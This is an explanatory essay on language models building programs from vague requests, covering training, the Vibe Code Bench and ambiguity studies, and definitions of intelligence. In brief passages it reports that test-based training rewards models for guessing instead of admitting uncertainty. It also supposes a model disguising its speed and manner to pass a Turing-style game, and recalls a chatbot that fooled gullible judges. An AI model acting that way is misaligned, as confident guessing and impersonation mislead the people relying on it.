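# Language models that write working programs from vague prompts: whether this is intelligence, and how well it is understood

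## What it means to turn a vague request into a working program

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict the next piece of a text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Program code is also text, so a model can write programs as well as essays. The better models of 2026 can take a description in ordinary language, write the files that a web application needs, run the result and repair much of what breaks, so a person who has never programmed can use them to get software.

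The practice is called "vibe coding", a term that Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined in February 2025 in a post on X (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Karpathy described accepting every change the model proposed, pasting error messages back without comment, and working as though one could "forget that the code even exists". Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, treats that phrase as central to the term's meaning: the user prompts, tries the program and prompts again, without looking at the code. Many people now also use the term when programmers let a model write all the code but still review it, which Fowler prefers to call agentic programming. Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction between judging a program by what it does and reading it line by line. Someone who judges only by what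 the program does will miss any choice the model made that doesn't show on the screen, and Fowler warns that errors can go unnoticed in the same way.

### How developers train a model to write code

The network does not operate on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, short strings such as a word, part of a word or a bracket, and replaces each with a number. For any run of tokens the network computes a probability for every token that might come next; the software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. Ge and colleagues write the probability of a whole program as a product of these single steps:

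$$P_\theta(Y \mid I, K, E) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C_t)$$

Here $Y$ is the program, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens already written, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters. $I$ is the person's instructions, $K$ is the relevant parts of any existing project, and $E$ is the environment in which the code will run. $C_t$ is the part of these available to the model at step $t$. The person's intention affects the calculation only through the words they typed.

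In the first stage, pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text and code through the network and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The code comes largely from public sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects. The Stack v2, one of the collections that Ge and colleagues describe, holds 67.5 terabytes in 619 programming and markup languages. The developers of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from Alibaba, chose a mixture of 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics, which gave results on average more than 20% better than code alone.

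A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably carry out requests, so developers next train it on pairs of instructions and good answers. Some of these pairs come from existing projects. Programmers usually describe each change to a project in a short message, and the CommitPack dataset uses these messages as instructions and the changed code as the answers.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, most directly affects whether a program works. The model writes code, a computer runs it against tests, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more probable. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), this is attractive because unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) verify correctness directly and at scale. Its developers also had models write the tests, and kept the ones on which the most candidates agreed. In *Rufus-Air*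 (2026), an openly published training recipe, a coding attempt can involve hundreds of actions, and the whole attempt earns 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise, with no credit for good steps along the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to training after the first stage and to extra computation during use, and less of it to model size alone.

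A test checks only what its author put into it. Training a model to pass tests therefore favours programs that meet stated requirements, but does not necessarily favour those that also meet unstated ones.

### Vague requests and three grades of "working"

A request is vague, as the term is used here, when it fits several programs that behave differently and the person would accept only some of them. For example, "an app to keep track of my habits" leaves open whether a habit repeats every day or three times a week, whether one missed day resets a streak, whether the app should send reminders, and whether the record should survive a change of phone. Each distinct behaviour the request allows is an interpretation of it, and the choice a model makes on an open point is a default.

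A request can leave some details open without being vague. Someone who wants a habit tracker doesn't mind what the code calls its variables, because two programs that differ only in those names behave identically. Ge and colleagues observe that requirements often take shape while people try a program out, so the user may have no view on a detail that does matter, such as how streaks work, until the first streak disappears.

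"Working" can also mean three things. At the lowest grade, the program runs, meaning that it starts and something appears. At the second, it passes tests, meaning that it shows particular behaviours somebody has written down. At the highest, it does what the person wanted. A habit tracker that opens on an empty page with a dead button runs. One that stores a habit and still shows the tick after a restart would pass a test for storing and ticking. If it then erases a forty-day streak because the user was ill for a day, it may have passed every test anyone wrote and still be the wrong program. A program the person would have been happy with can also fail a test that was written for a different interpretation of the request.

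### From the sentence to the running program

A model on its own produces only text. It needs a harness, the software around it, to run code, read errors, use tools and try again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in enough detail to follow the habit request through such a system.

When the user types a sentence, the harness places it at the end of a prompt that also contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, the permissions that apply and the working folder. Software converts the prompt into tokens, and the model generates more tokens in response. These form either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to the operating system. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of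 times, until the model produces a message without a tool call.

For the habit tracker, the model's early calls would probably create an empty project and install some libraries. The model would then write the files for a page that lists the habits, a form for adding one, and a database table to hold the record. The table may already contain a default choice about what to record. If it stores a yes or no for each day, it suits "meditate" but cannot record eight glasses of water, and a user who never opens the code will discover this only when they try to enter the water.

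Next the harness builds and starts the program, which commonly produces errors. On the results page for *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a large test of such systems, Vals AI notes that most models got their installation commands wrong on the first try, while the best generally succeeded on the second or third. The harness adds the error to the prompt, and the model generates a correction. If the harness includes a browser, the model can also open the finished app, add a habit, tick it and reload the page to check that the tick is still there. The run ends with a message telling the user that the work is done or, as Bolin notes, asking a question.

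### Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models succeed at this for complete web applications. Its 100 specifications range from personal tools, such as a habit tracker, to systems for approving a company's purchases, and 50 of them form the test set. Each model gets up to five hours per application, with a terminal, a browser, a database and, where the application needs them, test versions of email and payment services. It is told not to consult the user.

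An automated agent then opens the finished application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It follows 964 fixed scripts, called workflows, with 10,131 steps in total. In one workflow, for a small social network called Zeeter, the agent tries to publish a post of 281 characters, checks that the application refuses it, and then publishes one of 280. A workflow passes when at least 90% of its steps succeed. *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) traces this threshold to the rate at which human testers agreed with one another. An application that does not start fails all its workflows. The score is the share of workflows passed, averaged over the applications, so it belongs to the second grade of "working".

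In the March 2026 paper, the best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.77% overall, with 81.88% on the 23 easiest applications and 13.13% on the eight hardest. By 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's leaderboard with 93.77%. The two top scores are comparable because both come from the same modified version of the open-source OpenHands harness, and because Vals AI's leaderboard, for which it reran every model after releasing version 1.1 of the benchmark on 24 February 2026, lists GPT-5.3-Codex at the same 61.77% as the paper. In about eight months, the best system's failure rate fell from 38% of workflows to 6%. Vals AI says that no model yet consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

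These scores depend on the harness as well as the model, so one should be careful about crediting them to the model alone. Vals AI lists GPT 5.5 at 69.85% in OpenHands, 67.39% in a harness from the company Factory and 58.19% in OpenAI's own Codex. The Codex runs were much shorter, about 12 minutes against 32, so some of the gap may be due to running time.

Tran and colleagues also found that models that used the browser more while building, mostly to try out their own application, tended to score higher. Across the 16 models, the correlation was r = 0.72 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect positive relation and 0 is none), and it held when they controlled for the time each model took. The number of file edits hardly correlated with the score (r = 0.09). GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per application and scored 53.50%, while the related GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9.4 times and scored 37.91%.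 Checking its work plausibly helps a model, but more capable models may both check more and build better, and the study did not vary the amount of checking to separate these explanations.

The grader is another source of doubt. The agent that clicks through the programs is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It agreed with human testers on 86.4% of steps, while the testers agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6%. When GPT-5.2 did the grading, agreement with humans dropped to 36.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems reliable enough to detect large differences, such as the climb from 61.77% to 93.77%, but not to rank the first three models on the November list, which are less than two points apart. Tran and colleagues did not score security, visual design or code quality, so a program that passes may still be poor in any of these.

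For vague requests, the most important limit is in the specifications. They are short and non-technical, meant to resemble what a vibe coder would write. But the designers also required that every tested feature be stated in the specification or be clearly implied by it, as a qualified engineer would judge. Krishnan acknowledges that the prompts are therefore longer than the usual vibe-coding shorthand and present the application "unambiguously", so that independent developers could each pass every test. One that he mentions is for a daily habits tracker, where the word "daily" settles a point that the one-line request leaves open.

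The Zeeter specification shows how the rule applies when a requirement is still vague. It requires posts to be sorted by "Trending" but doesn't define the word. The corresponding workflow publishes two posts, adds a like to the older one and checks that it now ranks first. Almost any reasonable formula for "trending" would pass, so the result hardly depends on which one the system chooses. Vibe Code Bench therefore measures how well a system builds what somebody has described, and hardly measures how well it guesses what they meant. Other researchers have tested that kind of guessing with requests that really are vague.

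### Two questions about the ability

Whether a system that builds programs in this way is intelligent depends partly on what one takes intelligence to be, for example performance on tasks or efficiency in learning new ones. A separate question is how far researchers can explain how the models do it. They have scientific understanding of a model to the extent that they can predict and explain its behaviour.

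Whether a model is intelligent and how well we understand it are separate questions. Engineers understand pocket calculators completely, yet hardly anyone thinks they are intelligent, and people recognised intelligence in each other for thousands of years before anyone had heard of a neuron. A full account of how a model turns a sentence about habits into a working habit tracker would not by itself show that the model lacks intelligence, since anything intelligent presumably works by some mechanism. The lack of such an account would not show that the model is intelligent either, because unintelligent things such as turbulent rivers are also hard to predict.

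The question of whether these models are intelligent is related in one way to the question of how well they are understood. On some views of intelligence, it matters how a system arrives at its result, for example whether it works the result out or retrieves something it had stored. Anyone who holds such a view has reason to treat discoveries about how a model works internally as evidence about its intelligence. But the fact that researchers have not yet made those discoveries is not evidence either way.

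## Where the details missing from the request come from

A one-line request for a habit tracker leaves out what should happen to a streak when the user misses a day. The program has to handle that case, so the model must supply a rule from somewhere other than the request.

### A request as a set of interpretations

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, represent a task description $d$ by the set of programs that would satisfy it:

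$$\mathbb{I}(d) = \{P_1, P_2, \dots\}$$

Each member is one interpretation, and the program the person wants, $P^*$, is among them. An idealised formula shows what a model would have to do to answer well:

$$p(\text{program} \mid \text{request}) = \sum_{\text{intentions}} p(\text{intention} \mid \text{request}) \times p(\text{program} \mid \text{intention}, \text{request})$$

The first factor is the probability that somebody who typed these words had that intention. The second is the probability of writing a particular program for somebody who had it. Nobody has shown that a language model calculates the two separately, but the formula distinguishes two ways to fail. A model can guess the wrong intention and implement it correctly, or guess the right one and write a faulty program. Vibe Code Bench measures almost only the second kind of failure.

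Suppose 70% of the people who ask for a habit tracker want a missed day to reset the streak, and 30% want the program to forgive one missed day. A flawless programmer who can't ask which version each person wants does best by always building the reset, which suits 70% of them. Choosing at random in the same proportions would suit only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But always building the reset means the other 30% get the wrong program however many times they ask.

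A model can have good defaults on every point and still often deliver the wrong program, because most requests leave several points open at once. If five open choices matter and each default is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. With twenty such choices, the probability falls to 12%. Asking one question that settles two of the five leaves three to guess and raises the probability from 59% to $0.9^3$, or 73%. In practice, errors are not always independent. A model that mistakes a request from a parent for one from an office manager will get several defaults wrong together, and when errors cluster like that, the chance of getting everything right is higher than these figures.

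### Models often settle on one interpretation

Several research groups have built tools on the assumption that when a request has several interpretations, a model given it repeatedly will write programs that behave differently. A tool could then detect the differences and ask the user a question.

Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used three collections of small programming problems: MBPP, with 378 tasks for beginners; HumanEval, with 164 short functions; and LiveCodeBench, from which they took 182 competition problems published after the models' training data ends. They also used versions of these problems that researchers had deliberately made vague, including separate ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of MBPP. For each task, they had each model write up to 25 programs, ran them all on the same inputs and grouped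 together the programs whose outputs matched. If every program fell into one group, the model had settled on the same interpretation every time, which is called semantic collapse.

One original MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Given the numbers 3 and 7.5 and the word "pear", a function might return 7.5 as the largest number, 3 as the largest whole number, or "pear" as the last item in alphabetical order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that return the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number.

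With ten programs per task, the models collapsed onto a single interpretation on between 50% and 73% of the vague MBPP tasks. Collapse does harm only when that interpretation is wrong, so the rate of wrong collapses matters more. On the original problems, the models collapsed onto a wrong interpretation for over 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. On the vague versions of MBPP, the rate rose to between 23% and 55%. Vagueness barely changed the rate on LiveCodeBench, probably because its problems include worked examples that make up for missing text. The unanimous wrong answers there are presumably due more to the difficulty of the problems than to vagueness.

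These figures are slightly unfair to the models, because the right answer to a vague task is whatever the original version specified, and if the rewriting deleted the only clue, no programmer could recover it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 12.9% of the contradictory MBPP tasks at the first attempt, and it's not obvious that a person would do much better. The more serious problem is that an observer can't tell a safe guess from a doubtful one.

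Drawing more programs helps to find out whether a model has a second interpretation in reserve. Suppose that each fresh attempt has a probability $\epsilon$ of showing one. The chance that $k$ attempts all miss it is $(1-\epsilon)^k$. To rule out a probability of 5% or more with 95% confidence, one needs $0.95^k \le 0.05$, which gives

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \right\rceil = \lceil 58.4 \rceil = 59$$

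After 59 identical answers, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of further attempts would produce another interpretation. For the 25 programs that Richter and Papadakis drew, the same formula gives a weaker bound of about 11%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 programs, which they estimate would cost over $391 for one run through MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Getting the same answer repeatedly can bound the chance that the model will write something different next time, but not the chance that the answer is wrong, because the calculation doesn't include what the person intended. A model that returns 7.5 every time, however many times it is asked, is still wrong for somebody who wanted 3.

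### What clarifying questions recover

A model can ask the user for missing details. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much this helps, using 500 real problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs and feature requests from public Python projects. They had GPT-4o shorten each report, mostly by removing code snippets and error messages, and then tested models in three settings: with the full report, with the shortened report and no chance to ask, and with the shortened report and a simulated user who had the full one. Asking raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% relative to the shortened report alone. When they could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

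These gains came from a prompt that required the models to ask questions. Without being prompted to ask, they almost never did. In a separate experiment, each model received either a full or a shortened report and was told it could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports. When the instructions described questions as critical to success, the figure fell to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions on any of the shortened reports, whatever the instructions. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the simulated user was probably more patient than most real users.

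A tool that looks for disagreement among a model's programs only partly solves the problem of when to ask. Richter and Papadakis simulated one, with a second model playing the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, well short of the 75.8% the model achieves with the original wording. On 23% of the tasks, the model's programs agreed on a wrong interpretation from the start, so the tool asked nothing. Its questions could also fail to address the missing detail, because they covered only the differences among the model's own programs. For example, if two wrong programs differ in how they handle an empty list, the tool asks the user about empty lists.

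Requests for whole projects leave far more open. For *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed requirements documents for 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages, averaging nearly 7,000 tokens each. They then produced three vaguer versions of each document. The vaguest is a short request in the style of a non-technical manager and omits slightly more than 20 details on average. The middle version restores some of these. The fullest omits only a few details, such as deliberate misspellings and arbitrary constants. These were chosen because they can't be guessed, even with sensible defaults, so the model has to ask for them.

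The model may put 16 questions to a simulated user, who can reply only from a stored set of answers. Hidden tests then compare the finished program's output with that of the original project. At the vaguest level, the six models got these results in the Claude Code harness:

| Model | Tests passed, all 480 projects | Tests passed, 50 smaller projects | Hidden requirements recovered, all projects |
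|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 48.2% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 53.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.0% | 36.6% | 56.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.6% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.8% | 40.2% | 57.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 44.3% |

Newer models would probably do better, since the leaders on Vibe Code Bench now score well above GPT-5.5, which ranks first or second here.

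The failures come partly from vagueness and partly from the size of the projects, which are hard to build from any description. To separate the causes, Peng and colleagues tested the other levels of detail on the 50 smaller projects. Four of the six models did best with the complete document, but pass rates did not rise steadily as the request became fuller. They also tried attaching every stored answer to the vaguest request before work began, so that the model had no need to ask. The same four models still did worse than with the complete document. Fragments of information were evidently less useful to them than a coherent description.

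Allowing more questions did not always help either. When Peng and colleagues let GLM-5.1 ask up to 8, 16 and 24 questions, its programs passed 22.9%, 37.4% and 34.4% of tests respectively. It recovered more requirements with 24 questions than with 8. The five-choice calculation assumes that the program will match every answer the user gives, but in a long project a model can get an answer and then fail to act on it.

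Which questions a model asks also matters. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions on average and Qwen 3 Coder asked six, but Claude obtained nearly as much information because it read the existing code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes an attempt to train models directly to ask useful questions. The researchers measured how much different types of missing information affect success, then used the results to design the training objective.

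### When a shorter description does better

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, found that removing a detail from a good description sometimes helps a model write correct code. They altered problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench by replacing precise words with vaguer ones, deleting one requirement, or adding typing errors. Ten models then attempted the originals and the altered versions.

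Deleting a requirement from HumanEval's short descriptions lowered the share of problems solved by 11.8 percentage points on average. On LiveCodeBench the drop was only 0.9 points. A LiveCodeBench problem usually gives the same information several times, in the prose, the constraints and the examples, so if a detail is deleted from one of them, a model can often recover it from the others.

The average change was small because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With vaguer wording, each model solved about 41 LiveCodeBench problems that it had failed with the original wording, and failed about 43 that it had solved. In one problem, the task is to find the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between any two cities. One model subtracted the longest single road instead and answered 14 where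 the right answer was 11. When Akli and colleagues deleted the line that gave the maximum length of a road, the model used the correct formula. They think that the limit, next to a warning about large numbers, had led the model to use a memorised shortcut.

That is plausible for this problem, but the totals don't show that it happens often. Akli and colleagues emphasise that two or more models improved on the same problem in 69 cases after vaguer wording and in 27 after a deletion. If the ten models' 411 improvements after vaguer wording had fallen at random across the 1,055 problems, about 58 problems would have received two or more, nearly as many as they found. The 294 improvements after a deletion would have produced about 32 such problems, more than they found. Much of the effect may be that small changes in wording can turn a model's failure into a success, or the reverse.

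In a smaller study, *Vibe Coding Ate My Homework*, Barbour (2026) gave four models simple Python tasks at three levels of technical detail. He expected the more technical prompts to produce more reliable programs, but reports that his results challenged that expectation. A person can give technical detail about how to write a program without adding anything about what they want it to do.

### Four sources of the missing details

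When a model correctly supplies a detail missing from the request, that detail can come from human-written code and text, reinforcement learning, running the program, or the user's corrections.

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, gives a good example of the first on his website, Essence of Software. It dates from when GPT-4 was current. His father had recorded the family tree in a large text file. Jackson gave ChatGPT only his own entry, which included the line `0001 chld 02 0505 0014`, and asked for code to read it. He did not explain the format, but the model took this line to mean that person 0001 has a second child, person 0505, whose other parent is person 0014. An earlier line recorded a marriage to 0014, which would have helped. But someone who knew nothing about families or record-keeping could not have made the connection, and Jackson attributes the model's success to its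 knowledge of the domain.

In Jackson's next example, the prompt gave the model no cue to use that knowledge. He asked for code that connects "nodes" and associates "items" with them, without mentioning that he was thinking of friends and their posts. The program made the connections one-way, so if Ann befriended Bob, she could read his posts but he couldn't read hers. This was a reasonable choice, since one-way connections are common in abstract graphs. When he asked for the same thing as a friend feature for a social media app, the model followed the conventions associated with the word "friend" and made friendship mutual. It also let users read their own posts, which his description, taken literally, did not allow.

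Sometimes the model's training supplies something closer to a memory of the particular task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that Qwen 3 Coder filled in missing facts about a project from prior knowledge of that project. Akli and colleagues found that rewording HumanEval's descriptions left Claude Sonnet 4's score almost unchanged, but that renaming the functions as well lowered it by 7.3 points. HumanEval has been public for years, and its function names may prompt a model to recall memorized solutions. But a good function name also helps explain the task, so people might do worse without it too.

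Reinforcement learning changes which of these inherited details the model prefers. Rewarding programs that pass tests also favours the choices the test writer had in mind. In the Qwen3-Coder-Next recipe, models write the tests and the majority view decides which ones to keep. Training this way could strengthen the most common interpretation at the expense of the others and so contribute to semantic collapse, although Richter and Papadakis regard the causes of that collapse as an open question.

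The same training may explain why models seldom ask questions. Barbour points out that a model which admits it doesn't know is certain to fail a test, while one that guesses has some chance of passing. If no user is present during training to answer questions, asking earns no reward, and the training reinforces guessing. Requiring models to ask questions worked in *Ambig-SWE*, which suggests that they are still able to ask but tend not to.

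Running the program supplies facts that neither the training nor the user provided, such as which version of a library is installed or how a file is laid out. It reveals what the user wants only if someone has written that in a form that can be run. Peng and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.1 on the 50 smaller projects. In both conditions the model could ask for sample inputs and expected outputs. When it also had them as files ready to run, its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it recovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements. Some of those samples were also among the final tests, but they report that the gain extended to tests the model had not seen. An ordinary habit tracker has no such files, so running it will reveal a crash but not that the user wanted a grace day.

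The user can supply missing details, usually after seeing a version of the program that lacks them. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, reconstructed 298 tasks from records of developers working with programming agents, 242 from public projects and 56 from a company. In 87.6% of the tasks, the final requirements depended on something the developer wrote after the opening message. They also had a model write up the requirements from different parts of the record and compared the results with an independent list. For tasks completed in a single session, requirements written from the first message alone covered 49% of the list, and those written from the whole conversation covered 78%. For tasks that ran over several sessions, the figures were 26% and 75%.

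These were developers, who probably describe software more fully than a beginner would. Some of what they added later was also new. Lu and colleagues classified the contributions of sessions that continued earlier work, and found that 27.6% changed or replaced an earlier requirement. The formula at the start of this section assumes that the person has a definite intention when they type the request. If they don't have one yet, the model can't infer it, however good it is at guessing.

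### Who deserves the credit

If so much of a program's detail comes from other people, the model may not deserve credit for it. The best-known version of this objection comes from Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. She describes language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print, libraries and internet search, that gives people access to what others have worked out. On this view, asking whether a model is intelligent is like asking whether a university library is. Children discover things nobody has told them by acting on the world and seeing what happens, whereas a model trained on human writing passes on discoveries people have already made.

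On this view, the designers of social networks worked out that users should be able to read their own posts, and in Jackson's example the model passed their idea on to him. This view need not be belittling, since print also passed on other people's ideas and it changed the world.

The natural reply is that human programmers also inherit their defaults. A programmer who makes a streak reset at midnight did not invent streaks, and probably picked up the rule from other apps. If programmers got no credit for using inherited details, very little commercial programming would earn any. Choosing the right convention for a request also takes skill, and the exception for one's own posts was a good choice that Jackson had not asked for.

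Gopnik can accept most of this, since she claims that people both transmit culture and add to it. Routine requests are not enough to tell whether a model also adds to culture, because a competent programmer would fill in the missing details with the same conventions.

A stronger objection to the comparison with a library is that developers now train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of running its own attempts. The training environment is narrow, and people often design the tests, but a program that passes need not resemble anything a person has written. The comparison therefore fits the first stage of training better than it fits reinforcement learning.

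A request with no close precedent would be a fairer test of both positions. Suppose somebody asks for a habit tracker in which friends can lend each other days of their streaks. The request doesn't say whether lending shortens the lender's streak, or whether the borrower loses the borrowed days if the lender then misses a day and loses the whole streak. Existing conventions conflict on the second point, because a borrower keeps a loan of money when the lender goes bankrupt, but one missed day wipes out a whole streak. Someone who only passes on conventions would have to pick one of these, and it would suit the app only by luck. Someone who asked what the feature was for might reason that friends lend days to keep each other going, and conclude that the borrower should keep them. A model that gave this answer would have done more than look up a default, though whether it would comprehend its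 own rule is a separate question.

The reply about human programmers would fail this test if people regularly produced rules that suited the purpose while models used the nearest convention. Gopnik's view would be hard to defend if the models did about as well as the people. The existing evidence gives slight support to each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves about 31% of the LiveCodeBench problems published after its training data ends, so it is not limited to reproducing programs it has seen. But those problems are precisely stated, and many can be solved with standard techniques. In the road problem, a model apparently applied a familiar shortcut that did not fit, which is the sort of mistake we would expect if Gopnik is right. Jackson's request about nodes isn't much of a test, because he had hidden a familiar purpose that a human programmer could not have guessed either.

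None of these studies compared models with human programmers by giving both the same vague requests and then asking the people who wanted the software which choices suited them.

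## Intelligence defined by performance and by learning

If somebody ran that comparison and the models' choices suited people as often as the programmers' did, whether the models were intelligent would still depend on the definition of intelligence. Four well-known definitions depend only on what a system does, not on how it works inside. Alan Turing, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and Eliezer Yudkowsky focused mainly on how well a system performs, while François Chollet focused on how much practice it needs to reach that level.

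### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he judged too unclear to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if interrogators often get it wrong. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

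Language models have passed that mark. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in a test published in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human.

In a version of Turing's game for programming, a customer would send "an app to keep track of my habits" to two contractors, a programmer and a model, and guess which was which from their messages and finished apps. The model would have to wait a few days before delivering, because its speed would give it away. Turing saw this problem, and the player in his sample conversation pauses for half a minute before giving a wrong answer to a sum. Not asking about details such as streaks might also give the model away, since the models in *Ambig-SWE* almost never asked questions unless a prompt required them to. One line of instructions would fix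 both problems without making the model any better at programming. The game therefore measures how closely a model resembles a person, and a model could pass without programming well or fail despite programming well.

The result of a Turing test also depends on the judge. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that Turing replaced a question about intelligence with the easy problem of fooling an observer.

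Turing may not have meant the game as a definition of intelligence. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran points out that the 1950 paper is about thinking and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter, two AI researchers, wanted a definition that did not use people as the yardstick. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a sum:

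$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, the rule that picks its next action from everything it has seen so far. An environment, $\mu$, is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. The weighted sum of these rewards, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's intelligence.

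A toy example with two environments shows how the weights work. In the first, the agent has to repeat a word. The shortest program that simulates this environment is 2 bits long, so its weight is 1/4. In the second, the agent has to build a habit tracker for a customer with fixed tastes. The shortest program is 5 bits long, so the weight is 1/32. Real environments need far more bits. Agent A earns 0.9 for repeating words and 0.2 for the habit tracker, while Agent B earns 0.6 and a perfect 1.0.

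$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.2) = 0.231$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{32}(1.0) = 0.181$$

A comes out as more intelligent, although B is much the better programmer.

The ranking can change with the language used to write the simulating programs. If a different language had a short built-in command for the customer but none for repeating a word, so that the two lengths swapped, A would score 0.078 and B 0.269. Legg and Hutter knew that $K$ depends on the choice of language. Changing the language can alter $K$ only by a limited amount, but for short programs that amount can change which agent ranks higher. Easwaran objects on these grounds that an agent can be best on average only relative to a chosen distribution of problems, and that nothing could be a universal intelligence in this sense unless one distribution is objectively correct.

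The definition gives program writing almost no weight by itself, because a program that simulated a real customer and the computer the app runs on would be millions of bits long. Program writing would count mainly as a general-purpose method, if a model could do well in many simple environments by writing small programs. Nobody can calculate the sum, because there are infinitely many environments and no procedure finds $K$ for every one.

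Researchers can still build practical tests from the same mathematics. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues tested how well language models compress data into short descriptions and predict what comes next. He told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that tests based on human tasks mostly measure whether a system behaves like a person. On his measures, some newer models did worse than their predecessors, and he suspects that developers tune them for human-centred tests. His standard is a system that perfectly predicts everything that isn't random. No person meets that standard, so a low score doesn't mean the model ranks below people. But the results suggest that a model can improve at the tasks people set while getting worse at finding short descriptions of data.

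### Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimization

In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimising means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in one's preferences and would be unlikely to come about by chance. He proposed measuring optimisation in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of all possible outcomes to those at least as good as the one achieved.

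If the habit request leaves ten yes-or-no choices open, there are 1,024 possible programs. Suppose the user ranks four of them equally at the top. A model that delivers one of the four has produced a program in the top 1/256 of the possibilities, which is 8 bits of optimisation.

The answer changes if one counts every possible text instead of every reasonable program. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, or about $2^{16{,}610}$. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so writing any program that runs takes thousands of bits, and guessing the ten choices correctly adds only 8 more. On this count, a model that writes flawless code for the wrong app has supplied over 99% of the bits. The count over reasonable programs is probably closer to what matters to a user who has just lost a forty-day streak.

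"Efficient" means that the agent must reach its goal without using too many resources. A programming agent that finishes in half an hour seems very efficient, but less so after counting the computation used to train it. "Cross-domain" excludes systems such as chess programs, which optimise powerfully but only on a chessboard. It would also exclude a model that could only write web apps. The models that write programs from vague prompts also write essays and prove theorems, so they have a much better claim to being cross-domain than a chess program does, though how broad an ability must be to count as general is disputed.

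Pinker suggests a similar definition without either condition, something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A model that reads an error message and repairs an app clearly meets this definition. A thermostat arguably does too, since it uses a temperature reading to keep a room warm, which helps explain why Yudkowsky wanted a stricter definition.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

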